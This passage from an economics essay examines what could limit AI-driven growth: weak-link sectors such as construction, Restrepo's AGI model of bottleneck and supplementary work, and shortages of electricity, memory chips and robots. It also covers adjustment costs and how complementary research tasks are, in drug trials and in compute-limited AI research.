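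Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that if US construction productivity had grown by 1% a year since 1970, instead of falling by about 1%, productivity growth in the whole economy would have been about 0.18 percentage points a year higher, and output per worker would now be about 10% higher. They multiply the two-point difference by construction's sales as a share of GDP, about 9%, so this is another use of Hulten's theorem and only a first approximation. It leaves out, for example, that other sectors need buildings to grow. The Richmond Fed cites a study by Andrew Foerster and colleagues that accounts for construction's role in supplying capital to other sectors. They attribute about a third of the decline in trend GDP growth since the Second World War to construction alone.

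Even so, construction has behaved less like a weak link than one might expect. Its share of GDP has shown no long-run trend since 1950, despite the large rise in its relative price. If people could not do without the same amount of building, they should have spent a growing share of their income on it. They bought relatively less instead, roughly in proportion to the price increase, which suggests a σ close to 1 between construction and everything else. That inference is rough, because incomes and building rules changed at the same time. (If the rules stopped people from buying as much building as they wanted, the true σ could be lower.)

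### When suppliers improve unevenly

In Baumol's account, a stagnant sector takes up a growing share of the economy but does not stop other sectors from improving. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) propose in *Bottlenecks* that a lagging supplier also slows innovation in the industries that buy from it. Their leading example is the electric car. Software and sensors improved quickly, but the battery in the 1997 Toyota Prius could only assist a petrol engine. Car makers could not sell fully electric cars to a mass market until they had lithium-ion batteries, and better software would not have helped.

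To test the idea, Acemoglu and colleagues compared TFP growth in 462 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007 with TFP growth among each industry's suppliers. Industries grew faster when their suppliers improved faster on average. For a given average, they grew more slowly when some suppliers improved much faster than others. This unevenness increased greatly over the period, largely because of computers and electronics. The researchers estimate that manufacturing productivity would have grown about twice as fast in 1997–2007 if the unevenness had stayed at its 1977–87 level. They name pharmaceuticals, basic chemicals and turbine generators among the industries that held others back.

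A common shock might hit an industry and its suppliers together, so Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of supplier growth that they could predict from the same industries in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. They got similar results, and also found the pattern in patents. They still call their magnitudes suggestive and far from definitive. Their theory implies that productivity should take off once the lagging industries catch up. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes them describing this prediction as "perhaps even rash".

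In their *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, Fernald and Piga (2023) question the main results because the underlying productivity data look very different from other datasets. When they repeated the analysis with better data on broader industries, uneven innovation among suppliers appeared to be "if anything, good for growth". Broader industry categories may hide the differences that matter, since they can group batteries with the cars' other electrical parts. But a result that changes sign with the dataset is weak evidence about the whole economy. The mechanism is quite believable for particular products, and AI would probably make innovation more uneven, at least at first. Nobody has yet shown, however, that unevenness caused the American productivity slowdown.

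### Does growth need every sector?

So far, a sector that resists automation has been a problem to the extent that people cannot do without more of its output. Perhaps they can do without more of a good deal of it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a model of growth on this possibility. Total output depends on the amounts of many kinds of work, and people or computers can do each kind:

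X = L + Q/c

X is the amount of one kind of work, L is the human labour that goes into it, and Q is the computing power. The parameter c is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour.

Restrepo defines two classes of work by what happens as output grows without limit:

- Work is a *bottleneck* if, on every path along which output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit.
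- Work is *supplementary* if there is some path along which output grows without limit while both the amount of the work and the value of one more unit stay bounded.

His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, advancing science, and keeping order. His examples of supplementary work include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and, with some self-mockery, academic economics.

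This definition of a bottleneck is broader than the usual one. In the previous section's production function, the value of one more unit of a task is the task's weight times (Y/X)^(1/σ). If output Y grows without limit while the task's quantity X stays fixed, that value also grows without limit, whatever σ is. At σ = 2, an economy can grow forever without any additional bricklaying, but Restrepo would still count bricklaying as a bottleneck because its price would rise without limit. Work is supplementary only if people would at some point refuse to pay more for it and use something else instead.

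In the model, Restrepo assumes that the economy's computing power grows without bound and that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work, including physical and social work, at a finite computing cost c. From these premises he proves that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work. If only people did some bottleneck task, the amount done would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, so the value of one more unit would rise without limit. Because the cost of having computers do the task would stay bounded, it would eventually be worth automating, however large c is.

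From then on, output grows at the same rate as computing power. People may still work, but nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them with computers, so labour's share of income tends to zero. (If labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs, total wages are still at least as high as before AGI.) People may always do some supplementary work, because it is never valuable enough to justify using computers for it. Restrepo's result therefore implies that growth cannot depend on a sector that people keep for ever.

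The result concerns the long run, which could be far off. Until machines can do a bottleneck task, the people who do it earn a premium, and growth may be slow. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares this to the building trades, where construction workers on American data centres earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other projects.

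### A concert, a therapist, a care home and a court

The distinction can be hard to apply to particular jobs. Restrepo expects live performance to stay human because it is inessential to growth and costly to replicate. Farms, hospitals and power stations could all keep expanding even if the number of concerts never rose again. But his definition also requires the value of one more concert to stay bounded, which depends on whether one performer's concerts can substitute for another's. A famous singer can perform only so many nights a year, and if fans became a hundred times richer, they might well pay a hundred times more for a seat. Under the definition, the singer would be a bottleneck, although nobody would say that a shortage of tickets was holding back the economy. For concerts in general, the price should stay bounded because people who lose other jobs can learn to play an instrument.

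Restrepo accepts that a human touch in therapy may carry a premium but argues that enough computing power can make up for its absence. He imagines a system that matches the best therapists in the world, never tires, is always available and has perfect information about the client. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked the human touch. They surely would not, because what matters for the child is the cure, and people who now say they prefer a human doctor may change their minds as the difference in results grows. The argument is weaker for clients who go to therapy partly because another person has chosen to listen, since even a better machine would offer them a different service. Still, nothing else in the economy would stop if the number of human therapists stayed fixed, so therapy is probably supplementary for clients who insist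 on a human.

Elder care is harder to classify. Some of it is feeding and sheltering people, which Restrepo counts as bottleneck work, and some is keeping them company, which resembles hospitality. The patient in Jones and Tonetti's example, who is confused at night, needs both from the same carer. Today, a shortage of care would also limit other work, because many people would leave their jobs to look after a parent. If machines did most other work, the shortage would reduce total output much less, though it would matter just as much to the families. Care could then employ a large part of the workforce, as bricklaying does in the example at the start of this section, without stopping the rest of the economy from growing.

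Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary, but this seems to conflict with his claim that growth depends on decision making and on preserving order. A bigger economy produces more contracts and more disputes. If courts could decide no more cases than today, firms would wait longer to enforce contracts and would sign fewer. The number of judges may be less of a limit than it appears, because most of the work on a case is reading, research and drafting, which AI can do. If that work takes nine-tenths of a judge's time, the same judges could decide ten times as many cases while remaining responsible for every one. Beyond that point, growth would need more judges, more private settlements, or a change in who may decide cases.

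### What if some work has no finite cost?

Preference for human service directly challenges the premise that every c is finite. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, give the example of athletes, whom people watch for human struggle and achievement. A machine that ran faster would not supply the same thing. Yet Thompson and colleagues do not think this weakens the theory much. For growth to continue, AI only needs to be able to do some set of tasks from which output can grow without limit. Humans can keep doing the other tasks, as long as people would accept more of other things in their place at some finite price. This requirement is weaker than Restrepo's and more plausible.

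Thompson and colleagues are more concerned that people with rising incomes shift their demand towards health care, entertainment and education, which are largely the sectors that resist automation. Spending would then move towards these sectors even if their prices did not rise, and the Baumol effect would be stronger than σ alone suggests. Restrepo rules out this shift by assuming that if every kind of work doubles, so does its value to people. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep growing without bound, and point out that some materials, such as rare earth minerals, may limit growth whatever AI can do.

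Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, applies the challenge to physical work. The paradox in the title is that tasks people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, can be much harder for computers than mathematics. Bara supposes that for some physical bottlenecks c is infinite. He then combines cognitive and physical work at σ = 1, so that

growth = (1 − β) × growth of computing power + β × growth of effective physical labour

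where β is physical work's share of income. Labour's share now stays at β instead of falling to zero, and growth slows but does not stop. With β at one half, computing power growing by 22% a year and no growth in physical labour, output grows by about 10% a year, around five times the American trend.

An infinite cost is hard to defend for most physical tasks. A nurse's body and brain are a finite physical system that can turn a patient over in bed, so a machine could presumably do it too, even if it is expensive and decades away. In Bara's own numerical example, the cost is finite but ten million times higher for physical than for cognitive work. Computers then take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. An infinite cost makes more sense where the customer insists on a person, as with athletes, but much of that work is supplementary.

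Bara's fast growth also depends on setting σ at exactly 1. If σ were 0.5, with physical work fixed and accounting for half of all costs, output could never more than double, however much computing power the economy had. If machines that do physical work then took 92 years to arrive, output would stay close to that limit for most of a century.

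## Physical inputs: energy, chips, robots and construction

In Bara's example, computers take over physical work some 80 years after cognitive work. Robots are only one of the physical inputs that could run short, and the shortages do not all affect growth in the same way. Land and oil exist in fixed amounts, which limit output if nothing can replace them. People can build more power stations, grid connections and chip factories, but each takes years, so a shortage of them delays growth. Dexterous robots are scarce because nobody yet knows how to make them work well enough. Until someone does, people will keep doing the jobs that need hands, and the formulas for weak links apply to those jobs.

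Current supply delays are a poor guide to the long-run limits on growth. A six-year wait for a turbine is little evidence of how rich an automated economy could become, and a future shortage of land would not show up in any queue today.

### Land and minerals

The ceilings are real but mostly far away. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for a 65-fold expansion. If output needed land in strict proportion and grew by 30% a year, it would fill that land in 16 years. At 2% a year, the same expansion would take more than two centuries. A ceiling can therefore be perfectly real and still leave room for a decade or more of explosive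 growth. (People would object long before then, of course, because much of the remaining land is farmland and forest.)

Erdil and Besiroglu use the historical record to estimate a roughly 40% chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with income. One observation is weak evidence for a probability, and they lower their estimate after examining land, energy and capital. They think such inputs are unlikely to block explosive growth.

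Minerals are less rigid than land because miners can turn to poorer ores at a higher cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that even large cost increases would do little to slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. But an input's small share of costs can understate its importance, as the example of lost software showed. If production needs minerals in fixed proportions and they become ten times as expensive to extract, each unit of output would cost 9% more, and the economy would produce about 8% less with the same resources. If they became a hundred times as expensive, it would produce half as much, so Binder's claim holds for a tenfold increase but not a hundredfold one. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and calculates that an automated economy without fossil fuels would grow more slowly, doubling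 in closer to two years than one.

### Electricity

AI companies have already run into delays with electricity. Satellite tracking by the International Energy Agency (IEA) shows that the capacity of data centres built for AI has more than tripled in 18 months, doubling in less than a year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts growth in world electricity demand at 3.6% in 2026, a rate at which demand would double in about 20 years. AI's electricity use can grow faster than total supply for a while because it is still a small share of demand. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, or about 3% of the world's electricity.

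Gas turbines have some of the longest waits. At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had turbine orders for 116 gigawatts (GW), up from 100 GW three months earlier, and was taking reservations for 2031, as Martucci reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Its rival Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more, according to Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026), puts global manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year. At that rate, the two companies' backlogs alone would take all the world's manufacturers nearly three years to build.

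Buyers and manufacturers are both responding to the gas turbine shortage, as one would expect if it is a delay rather than a lasting limit. Some data centre developers are looking for used turbines. Others are installing industrial boilers with steam turbines, because new gas turbines would not arrive until 2032 (Robb, 2026, *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*). The big manufacturers are expanding production, and the Italian firm Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Siemens Energy now expects that high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). A manufacturer that expected the boom to end soon would not build a factory for it.

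New power plants also need a grid connection. At the end of 2024, developers were waiting to connect 1,400 GW of generation and about 890 GW of storage in the United States, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025). Most of this capacity will never be built. Of the capacity that applied for connection between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%, according to figures cited by the American Public Power Association. Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Much of that time goes on studies and agreements, so faster construction would only partly shorten the wait.

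For now, these delays hold back AI itself more than the rest of the economy. The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term scenarios for data centres less likely, despite booming investment. Developers can generate their own power from gas, but they have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than they need to make it reliable, and join the same queue for turbines. Efficiency gains help a good deal, since energy use per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people are also switching to reasoning and agentic tasks that can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text tasks.

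Elsewhere in the economy, energy looks like a much weaker constraint. The IEA estimates that growth driven by AI would make world energy demand in 2035 only 1% to 4% higher than it would otherwise be, assuming the growth comes mainly in knowledge-intensive services in rich countries. An economy that used AI to build millions of robots, and the steelworks to supply them, would need far more energy.

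### Memory chips, and who pays for the shortage

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. A shortage of this memory developed over about six months, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. A new memory factory takes years to build and equip, so this is another delay, but it has not stopped computing power from growing. Trammell and Korinek noted that the stock of Nvidia chips was still doubling about every ten months in early 2026.

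A memory chip shortage that began with AI is also raising prices for other buyers. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by the New York Fed economist Simone Lenzu, reports that memory prices have risen substantially and that the increase is reaching buyers of consumer electronics. Lenzu, who is not speaking for the bank, argues that AI lowers inflation only if it raises productivity faster than it raises the costs of adopting it. At present, firms are spending heavily on reorganisation and data systems while AI developers compete for chips, power and specialised workers.

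Estevao (2026) makes a similar argument about the grid in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Energy bottlenecks could delay the spread of AI, keep core inflation higher, and overheat some regions while other industries stay weak. Neither economist estimates the size of these effects, but the mechanism is sound, because an electrician who wires a data centre cannot wire a hospital that month. AI can therefore slow other sectors slightly during the build-out, before it helps them.

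### Why robots lag behind

The roboticist Hans Moravec, after whom the paradox is named, explained it by evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard partly because their brains are not very good at it. Computers do not share that history, so there is no reason to expect the same skills to be easy for them.

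Training data for robots is also scarce. Language models learned from existing text, but there is no comparable record of what people's fingers feel as they thread a cable through a wall. Developers collect such data slowly, often by having people steer robots remotely. Mistakes can also be more serious than errors in a draft contract, since a robot can injure a patient by lifting them badly.

Most robots at work today avoid the problem by repeating known movements in places designed for them. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and more than 600,000 new installations. At that growth rate, the number in operation would double every eight years. About 2 million of the robots in operation are in China's factories, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*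 (2026). South Korea has the most robots relative to its manufacturing workforce, at 1,066 per 10,000 employees, so even there workers outnumber robots by more than nine to one.

Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from almost nothing. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output has been doubling every six months. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model for around $13,500, though the best humanoids cost about $100,000. But Denain and Rivière note that most humanoids cannot do much useful work, and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing.

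Most of the evidence on general robot manipulation comes from demonstrations. Binder cites systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The same general-purpose methods now handle soft and irregular objects that earlier robots could not. Rewiring a renovated building is still much harder, because every wall is different and a fault may stay hidden for years.

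Binder's strongest point is that the machinery has long been good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through them, so a machine can do skilled physical work if something competent controls it. If the missing part is control, better software could quite suddenly make existing designs useful. Remote surgery still depends on someone to prepare the patient and the room, so it does not prove that a robot could do every manual job, but it does make it harder to argue that useful robots are many decades away.

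The 80-year gap in Bara's example depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. The example assumes that the supply grows by about 22% a year. If it doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips does, the gap would last about 19 years. The example's starting figure for the whole world's AI computing power is also less than one Nvidia H100 chip can deliver in a year, so Bara's dates are not forecasts.

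### Robots that build robots

The main reply to concerns about physical bottlenecks is that AI could supply its own physical inputs. This argument rests on four premises: AI that can do all cognitive work can also control robots; the robots would be cheap compared with wages; manufacturers could make them quickly; and robots could then produce everything that robots need, including more robots. If all four hold, physical output would grow as fast as robots and their supply chain could reproduce themselves.

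The evidence on manipulation leaves open whether AI can control robots well enough to do physical work. Growth could start to speed up before this is settled, because AI can also direct people. Someone with little training could wear a camera and install a heat pump by following an AI's instructions. This would ease the shortage of skills but not the shortage of workers. Binder expects that more people might work in factories during the early boom.

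There is a strong case that robots would be cheap relative to the labour they replace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a capable humanoid costing $100,000 could pay for itself in about six months. Binder gets six weeks for a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour, assuming it works around the clock at a person's speed. It would take 25 weeks if the robot worked 40 hours a week, and nearly a year if it also worked at half a person's speed. Even that would be an excellent investment, so robots would still be cheap under much less favourable assumptions, at least until they become common enough to push wages down.

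Manufacturing would be slower at first. Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if humanoid robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting an existing car plant can take less than a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to lift a limb. Their current supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers got all of it. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

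Even the top of that range is small compared with a world workforce of about 3.5 billion. If each robot worked around the clock and did as much per hour as a person, ten million would do the work of about 40 million people, adding around 1% to the workforce each year. But if annual production then doubled every year for five years, the robots built in the fifth year would add the equivalent of more than a third of today's workforce. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build robots and assume that ordinary human engineers are in charge, so their figures cover only the start of the process.

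Binder uses US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast the complete loop could run. In a growing economy, each industry has to make enough to cover what other industries use up, what wears out, and the new capital they need to expand. For a single combined industry that reinvests everything, the growth rate is given by the earlier formula for machines that build machines, sA − d, with s at 1. For many industries, the calculation finds the fastest rate at which they can all expand together. Binder estimates that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months, not counting those delays.

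A cruder calculation gives slower but comparable growth. The United States produces about $27 trillion a year with a capital stock of about $70 trillion. If it could reinvest everything and 5% of capital wore out each year, capital would grow by about 34% a year and double in a little over two years. A robot economy would not need the housing that makes up much of the $70 trillion, but it would need robots. The fast growth comes mostly from reinvesting everything, whereas Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

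The estimate is of how fast such an economy could run, not how soon it could start. In Binder's own simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Total production also takes several years to double, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few spare machine tools to make them with. Binder does not think leftover human tasks would make much difference, because people could move into them. If one task in 20 still needed a person, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. That matches the formula for moving workers and machines at σ = 0, and it makes the same generous assumption that everyone can do the remaining jobs equally well.

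### What expansion costs

Rushing makes construction more expensive. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links spending on AI to automation and growth, includes this through an adjustment cost:

cost of expansion = I + aI²/(2K)

I is the value of new capital at normal prices, K is the existing stock, and a is a number of years that measures how hard it is to build quickly. For illustration, if a = 2, new capital equal to 5% of the stock costs 5% more than normal, and new capital equal to 41% of the stock costs 41% more. Fast growth remains possible, but it leaves less output for the next round of investment.

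*Explosive growth from AI automation* finds that investment delays would not prevent explosive growth if the world could expand its capital stock by 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached 15% in single years, so the world would need to double China's best rate, with help from AI. China's growth is limited evidence that this is possible, because China copied methods and bought machines that already existed elsewhere, whereas an automated economy would at first have no outside supplier for the machines it needed.

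*GATE* also allows for land or another input in fixed supply but, like Trammell and Korinek, sets σ between that input and everything else at 1, which rules out a ceiling on output. The model does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, a distinction that is likely to matter a great deal, according to its documentation. It can show how costly expansion slows the loop, but not whether robots will be ready to complete it.

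Erdil and Besiroglu call slow robotics one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. If full automation made the world 10,000 times richer but took 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year, well short of the 30% they count as explosive. They regard 30 to 40 years as the longest the transition could plausibly take.

### One input that grows slowly

Suppose that robots and their factories double every two years, or grow by about 41% a year. Suppose also that final output needs another input, such as grid electricity, that doubles only every ten years. That input grows by about 7% a year, roughly twice as fast as world electricity demand is growing now. If nothing can replace it and there is no surplus to start with, total output also grows by 7% a year, and most of the new robots stand idle.

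If other things can partly replace it, growth is roughly an average of the two rates:

growth ≈ (1 − s) × 41% + s × 7%

where s is the slow input's cost share. Let s start at 5%. When σ is below 1, the share rises as the input becomes scarcer, and growth falls towards 7%.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth at the start | 7% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Growth after 5 years | 7% | 21% | 35% | 39% |
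| Growth after 10 years | 7% | 8% | 25% | 39% |
| Growth after 20 years | 7% | 7% | 9% | 39% |
| Output after 20 years (start = 1) | 4 | 14 | 74 | 776 |

At σ = 0.3, an input that seemed almost negligible cuts growth from 39% to 8% within ten years, even though the number of robots still doubles every two years. The example also overstates how fast robots could multiply, because they need electricity too and could hardly keep doubling without it.

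By the tenth year at σ = 0.3, however, 97% of all income goes to whoever supplies the slow input. Investors would therefore put their money into producing more of it, and robots could help build it. If its supply then doubled every four years, as electricity does at first in Binder's simulation, growth would settle at 19% instead of 7%. Investment should increase the supply of turbines, reducers and memory chips in this way, because firms already know how to make them and mainly need more factories. It cannot increase the supply of land, and it may do little to speed up a grid connection that depends on a planning decision or on neighbours who oppose the project.

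## Research: experiments, computing power and the limits of more intelligence

New ideas are often the way around a shortage that investment alone cannot fix, and they account for most of the long-run rise in living standards. When land is scarce, for example, research can find ways to grow more food on it. In a talk for the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the earlier sections) gives the example of crossing the United States, which took five or six months by covered wagon and takes less than five hours by jet. Building more wagons could not have made the trip that fast. If AI speeds up research, the effect on growth could therefore outlast any gains from using AI in accounting or call centres.

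But research also consists of tasks that depend on one another. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins in seconds, while determining them in a laboratory could take years. A drug developer who knows a protein's shape still has to find a compound that acts on it, check that the compound is not poisonous, and test it on patients.

### Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research with the same production function that the weak-links section used for the whole economy. The inputs are research tasks, and the output is the rate of progress in a field, such as cancer treatment or solar cells. How much AI speeds up that field depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them per dollar, and how complementary the tasks are. Jones measures complementarity with a parameter θ,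 which is ρ in the earlier formula. His usual value, θ = −1, corresponds to σ = 0.5.

A laboratory in this model has a fixed budget and spends it wherever it brings the most progress, so money saved on one task goes to the others. If AI becomes infinitely good at its tasks, then

new rate of progress / old rate = (1 / share of costs that remains)^(1/(1 − σ))

which is the earlier formula for free tasks in the case where the freed resources move.

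People account for about two-thirds of research spending in rich countries, and machines, materials and buildings account for the rest. Suppose machines become infinitely good at everything they already do, while people keep all their tasks. Two-thirds of the costs remain, so at σ = 0.5 progress becomes (3/2)² = 2.25 times as fast. This overstates the gain, because much of the equipment is not something AI can replace. If AI covers only half of the non-labour tasks, and the telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings stay as they are, progress becomes only 1.44 times as fast.

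The factor rises much faster once AI takes over work from people. The table shows its upper limits if machines are infinitely good at all their tasks, both those they already did and those they take over.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
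| 50% | 4.8 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 48 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

Jones takes a tenfold speed-up as his test of whether AI is transformative, since the Industrial Revolution raised growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. At σ = 0.5, AI has to take over about half of all human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible, however good it is at them. Beyond that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less machines have to improve. They have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now if AI takes over 60% of the human tasks, but only 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%. Broad automation achieves little without better machines. In one of Jones's examples, machines take over every research task but are no more productive, on average, than today's research machines, and progress speeds up by a factor of only 2.25.

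The figure of 225 assumes that the centrifuges and telescopes become infinitely good too, a caveat Jones mentions only briefly. If half of the non-labour costs stay as they are, the formula gives about 18, and a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 78% of the human tasks instead of about half.

All these multiples describe the moment just after AI improves. If ideas get harder to find, part of the gain wears off as the field advances. A lasting gain of even 1.44 would be enormous: productivity growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards by about 15 in 150 years, while 2.6% multiplies them by about 47. Jones also points out that the bottlenecks are nested. A tenfold speed-up in software and mathematics would not make the whole economy grow ten times as fast, because slow progress in housing or medicine would hold down the average. (Fields also help one another, a feedback that a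 later section takes up.)

### How complementary are research tasks?

The main evidence for θ = −1 comes from research teams. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied how the abilities of co-authors and co-inventors combine in hundreds of fields. They found θ below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. When a strong researcher works with a weak one, the result tends to be closer to the weak one's standard.

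This is evidence that people's contributions are complements, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, because the study compares different people, not different machines, as Jones acknowledges in a footnote. A careless co-author can spoil a paper, but a shortage of laboratory time might not hold back a field as much, perhaps because someone very good at designing experiments needs fewer of them.

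Jones also argues that computers have already made some central research tasks almost free. A computer finishes in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet nobody thinks economics has advanced at anything like that rate since. Astronomers have superb telescopes but still do not know what dark matter is. These examples suggest that σ is below 1, but not how far below. If calculation once took up 10% of research costs, making it free would speed up progress by a factor of 1.2 at σ = 0.5 and 2.9 at σ = 0.9. That difference is huge for later automation, but it would be hard to detect in the history of economics, especially without knowing how the subject would have fared without computers.

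Jones proposes measuring σ directly by varying how well people or AI perform each part of a project and observing how the result changes. Researchers could use existing tests such as PaperBench, which splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded parts. The best system in 2025 managed about a fifth of them, and later models have presumably done much better.

### Mathematics and medicine

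The share of tasks that AI can do varies widely between fields. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a solution and testing it, and multiplies the productivities of the four stages together. Taken literally, this sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1 and rules out a ceiling on research productivity, since a hundredfold improvement in design would make research a hundred times as productive however slow the tests were. His examples are more useful than the formula because they show which stages still limit progress. In chip design, AI has cut the time needed to lay out circuits from months to hours, but engineers still have to decide what the chip is for and find out whether the factory can make it reliably.

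No stage of research in pure mathematics has to wait for a laboratory, a factory or a patient. A computer can do the testing as well, because it can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. AI settled several famous problems in 2026, including Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, which an OpenAI model disproved.

Testing a new drug in people takes years. Developers first test it for safety in a small group (phase 1), then look for signs that it works in people with the disease (phase 2), and finally compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group (phase 3). The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry association, published average times for 2011–2020 that add up to 10.5 years.

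| Stage | Average length | What AI could shorten | What still takes time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Choosing doses, planning the trial | Watching for side effects |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Finding suitable patients, analysing results | Waiting for patients to respond |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | Finding hospitals and patients, checking records | Waiting for relapses, recoveries or deaths |
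| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | Preparing and checking the application | The regulator's decision |

Oettl puts the cost at about $2 billion per drug and concludes that AI has moved the bottleneck from finding molecules to testing them. If finding a candidate takes five years and AI cut that to zero, a drug would reach patients after 10.5 years instead of 15.5, a reduction of only about a third.

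AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. In the same industry figures, only about 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, and about 70% of those that reach phase 2 fail there. If better candidates doubled the success rate in phase 2, the same number of early trials would produce twice as many new drugs, though developers would pay for twice as many phase 3 trials.

A ten-year wait also does not limit how many drugs companies can test at once. With enough money and volunteers, ten times as many good candidates could mean ten times as many new drugs a year, starting a decade later. The wait does more damage when researchers need the results of one trial before they can design the next treatment. They then get about three generations of treatments in 30 years, no matter how many trials they run side by side.

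Biology does not fix the timeline at ten years. In 2020, the first Covid vaccines went from first human trials to emergency authorisation in under ten months, because developers overlapped the trial phases, governments carried much of the financial risk, and the virus spread so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare. A trial of a treatment meant to slow Alzheimer's disease over five years could not produce results that quickly. For many other drugs, though, a good part of the delay comes from money, recruitment and paperwork, and some of that delay could shrink.

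### Experiments on computers

AI research looks more like mathematics than medicine because its experiments are digital. But the experiments still take chips and electricity, since a researcher with a new way of training models has to train some to find out whether it works. If a laboratory suddenly had millions of virtual researchers but no more chips than before, would the number of chips limit its progress?

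Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study the case where AI can replace human researchers and the supply of chips is fixed. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more virtual researchers, who improve the algorithms further. The outcome depends on σ between researchers and computing power for experiments. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and progress keeps accelerating as long as λ/β, the ratio from the first section, is also above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each improvement made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

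The estimate of σ uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. That response implies a σ of 2.58, so researchers and computing power look like good substitutes.

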